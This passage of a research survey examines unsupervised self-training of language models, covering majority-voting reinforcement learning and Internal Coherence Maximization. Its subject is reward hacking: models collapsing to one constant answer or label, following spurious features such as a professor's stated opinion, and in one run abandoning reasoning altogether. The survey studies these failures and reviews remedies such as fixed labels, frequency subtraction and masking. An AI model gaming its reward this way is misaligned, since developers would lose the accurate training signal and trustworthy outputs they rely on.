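The threshold is much lower on hard questions with many possible answers. Suppose a fraction *f* of samples say 1 regardless of the question, and the rest answer as before, with a fraction *m* of them giving the most common answer. If hardly any of the others say 1, then 1 wins the vote when

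*f* > *m* / (1 + *m*).

14% of samples are enough when *m* is 0.166, as in Zuo and colleagues' example, but an easy question where *m* is 0.90 requires 47%. This fits Shafayat and colleagues' finding that the harder set of problems led to an earlier collapse.

They also repeated their training on the 30 AIME problems and saw no collapse. For nearly every problem, the model came to give the same answer each time, but accuracy stayed high. With so few questions, a model can reach full agreement on each one separately, and it then gains no reward by giving one answer to all of them. Jurca and Faltings's theorem that some constant answer earns more reward than honesty assumes that honest participants sometimes disagree, and here the model's samples no longer do. With a large supply of new questions, the samples still differ on some of them, so a constant answer still earns more.

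### Ways to prevent the collapse

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. The first was to stop training early, using correct answers for 1% of the training questions to find when accuracy peaked. The second was to train only on the third of questions where the original model's answers agreed most, which prevented collapse for at least three passes. The third was to collect the original model's majority answers before training and use them as fixed labels. Training was then stable, and accuracy was comparable to the original method's. A constant answer no longer earns the full reward under this third remedy because the model can't change the labels by changing its answers, but the model can still learn the original model's mistakes.

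*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's answers to a question with its answers to a rephrased version. In its experiments, voting accuracy stayed stable, while it declined sharply with ordinary majority voting. A model that always answers 1 would still agree with itself on rephrased questions and receive the maximum reward, so the uninformative equilibrium still exists, but training seems less likely to reach it.

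Ye and colleagues still reward agreement, but they update only the formatting and the reasoning before the final answer, so the reward doesn't directly change the probabilities of the answer's words. The table shows average accuracy across nine tests of mathematics, coding and other skills.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority voting | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
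| Agreement, with final answers masked | 35.2% | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Correct answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

For methods that collapsed late in training, the table uses the best version of the model from before the collapse. The main advantage of masking is therefore that nobody has to find that version. A constant answer would still earn the full reward if the reasoning led to it, but the model would have to learn reasoning that ends in 1 for every problem.

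*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* adds a bonus for varied answers. In one set of tests that started from varied answers, every run collapsed when the bonus was 0.8 times the theoretically required size, and none collapsed when it was about 1.2 times that size.

Even when a model is prevented from giving the same answer to every question, its vote can still be wrong on a particular one. *What If Consensus Lies?* rewards the winning answer only when the consensus is strong, and penalises some unlikely answers. *Dual Consensus* (2026) makes a copy of the model unlearn its dominant answer and then votes again, on the assumption that a correct answer survives the unlearning better than a false one. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) checks answers with outside tools before the vote, and is the only one of the three methods to bring in information that the model's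 own answers don't contain.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish votes that are wrong because the sample was small from votes that are wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More cautious updates can limit the damage from small samples, and their method for doing so matched or beat the strongest alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons. But they point out that errors in the model's most likely answer are generally impossible to identify without outside supervision.

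Multi-task peer prediction suggests another change to the reward, subtracting the rate at which answers to different questions match. A model whose answers match the majority 60% of the time on the same question and 2% of the time on a different one would get an average reward of 0.58, and a model that always answers 1 would get 0. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a related subtraction, weighting each model's training by how much its response raises the probability of an answer combined from several models. But neither subtraction would stop a model from always answering with, say, the first number in the question, because such answers would always match on the same question and rarely match on different ones.

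### Labels that predict one another

Majority voting compares answers to the same question, whereas *Internal Coherence Maximization* (ICM) compares labels across questions. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, designed it for tasks that people can't judge reliably. Each item is a claim, such as a proposed solution to a maths problem, and the algorithm labels it true or false. It looks for the set of labels with the highest score on

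α × (sum over all items of ln P(label | item and all other labelled items)) − number of inconsistent pairs.

The probabilities come from a pretrained language model that has had no further training on human feedback. The model reads the other labelled items as examples and predicts the missing label. This first part of the score is called *mutual predictability*. The second part applies simple logical rules, for instance that responses A and B can't each be better than the other. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to speed up the search.

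The algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time. It repairs any inconsistencies, keeps changes that raise the score, and occasionally keeps one that lowers it so that it doesn't get stuck. Developers can then train a model on the finished labels or give it the labels as examples.

Models trained on these labels did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones, classifying 77.0% of maths solutions correctly rather than 78.1%, and scoring 90.9% rather than 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. On Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot responses, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on ordinary human labels. They also identified which of two blog posts had a male author 79.7% of the time, compared with about 60% for human annotators.

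Wen and colleagues also used a faster variant to train a chatbot based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Its average score matched that of a version that relied on high-quality human labels, though it scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and coding. Another model, which had been trained on human labels, did the scoring.

### Why identical labels score well

Mutual predictability has an uninformative solution in which every item gets the same label, since each label is then easy to predict from the others. Wen and colleagues note that this can inflate the score. When they removed the logical rules, the search almost always ended with identical labels on Alpaca but rarely did on TruthfulQA, possibly because the model can predict the correct labels on TruthfulQA much more easily.

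Suppose there are 100 statements, half of them true. If the other 99 labels are correct, the model gives each statement's correct label a probability of 0.80. If the other 99 labels are all "true", it gives "true" a probability of 100/101, whatever the statement is. Suppose also that half the statements agree with a professor mentioned in the text, regardless of whether they are true. If the labels mark agreement with the professor, the model gives each of them a probability of 0.95. The last column subtracts the logarithm of each label's overall frequency.

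| How the labels are chosen | Mutual predictability | After subtracting label frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | −22.3 | 47.0 |
| Everything "true" | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Fair coin | −69.3 | 0 |
| Agreement with the professor | −5.1 | 64.2 |

If the score is mutual predictability alone, giving every item the same label scores higher than labeling the items correctly. Subtracting the frequencies reverses this because, like the penalty in multi-task mechanisms, it removes the part of the prediction that needs no knowledge of the item. But the professor's opinion still scores higher than the truth, just as street numbers score higher than noise in the restaurant example.

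ICM relies on logical rules instead of this subtraction. The Alpaca data include each comparison in both directions, so giving both the same label is a contradiction. For maths solutions, the rule is that two different answers can't both be true. This is only a partial defence, because it rules out labelling everything true but still allows labelling everything false.

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports the same problem with a similar score, used to find the first mistake in each of many solutions. Correct labels scored well, but so did two uninformative patterns, which label every solution as wrong from the first step or every solution as free of mistakes. The paper adds a term to exclude both patterns.

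Subtracting frequencies would work less well when the true labels are very uneven. If 99 of 100 computer commands are safe, the correct labels could score at most 5.6 after the subtraction, even if they were perfectly predictable, while a feature that splits the commands evenly could score up to 69.3. Dasgupta and Ghosh's payments have the same weakness when nearly all tasks have the same answer.

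A good pretrained model offers some protection, since it should assign a low probability to a varied collection of statements all being true. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) prove that, for a closely related score, the prior closest to the process that generated the data gives the best worst-case guarantee of accuracy. They argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation of that process.

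### Replications and stress tests

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports trouble reproducing ICM with its published code. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labelled all 256 items. Accuracy near 50% doesn't show whether the labels were identical or followed some irrelevant feature. The paper also reports that the consistency rule for TruthfulQA uses the correct labels to decide which answers belong together, which can leak information about the truth.

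A simpler method feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples and makes them logically consistent, without calculating mutual predictability. Fine-tuning with this method closed 91% to 99% of the gap between an untrained model and one that had learned from correct labels. However, when Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 items to about 30,000, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve and some collapsed to 50% to 55% accuracy. Generating all the labels once, before training, avoided the collapse, as it had for majority voting.

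In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another feature is more noticeable than truth. They added remarks to maths problems saying that a professor favoured a particular answer, which they chose at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Unusual punctuation had a smaller effect, usually under 5 points. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

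The tests left out ICM, which takes a lot of compute to run, but included the method of feeding predictions back as examples, which had produced similarly accurate labels. Wen and colleagues found a related limit in their own experiment, where they defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentioning the sun.

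### Where the comparison with payment holds

Waggoner and Chen's theorem about uninformative equilibria also applies to majority voting, because the reward depends only on the answers. It doesn't cover ICM, because its proof requires that a participant's signal not affect their expected payment when the others ignore their own signals, and ICM's score depends on the text of each item as well as on the labels. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether giving every item the same label scores highest.

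Gao and colleagues' argument about features that take little effort to observe applies to both methods. They proved that a rule can't favour the intended signal over another feature that produces the same pattern of reports. A language model that reads the items can tell the features apart, but it has no incentive to favour the one the developer wants unless that feature is also the easiest to predict. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about undetectable majority errors in voting.

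The impossibility result about relabellings matters less here because Kong and Schoenebeck proved it for mechanisms that don't use the prior. A pretrained model has already learned what "true" and "false" mean, so swapping the two labels usually lowers ICM's score. Swapping them doesn't change the score of an older method, Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a direction in a model's internal activations along which a statement and its opposite receive opposite values. Wen et al. and Canavan et al. therefore both had to use correct labels to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

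Results about strict equilibria have little bearing on training, because they concern a participant who changes strategy alone, whereas a developer's update changes all the samples. The starting point and the path of training matter more, as they do in the models of learning from earlier sections. It helps that training usually begins with a model whose answers are informative. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that models with extensive pretraining in a subject could improve on rewards from their own outputs, while models without it mostly reached a high reward quickly and learned little that carried over to new questions.

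Developers also commonly penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour, which works somewhat like a preference for honesty. This penalty was weak in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments. They multiplied the divergence from the original model by 0.001, so an increase in agreement from 0.60 to 1.00 would outweigh any added divergence below 400.

The biggest difference between people and models is effort. A worker who always says 1 avoids the effort of looking, but none of the rewards described here penalizes a model for reasoning, so a slightly higher reward for informative answers could be enough to encourage them, if training can detect the difference among the noise. However, a model that always gives the same answer earns nothing extra by reasoning well, and by step 1,200 Shafayat and colleagues' model had stopped producing any reasoning.
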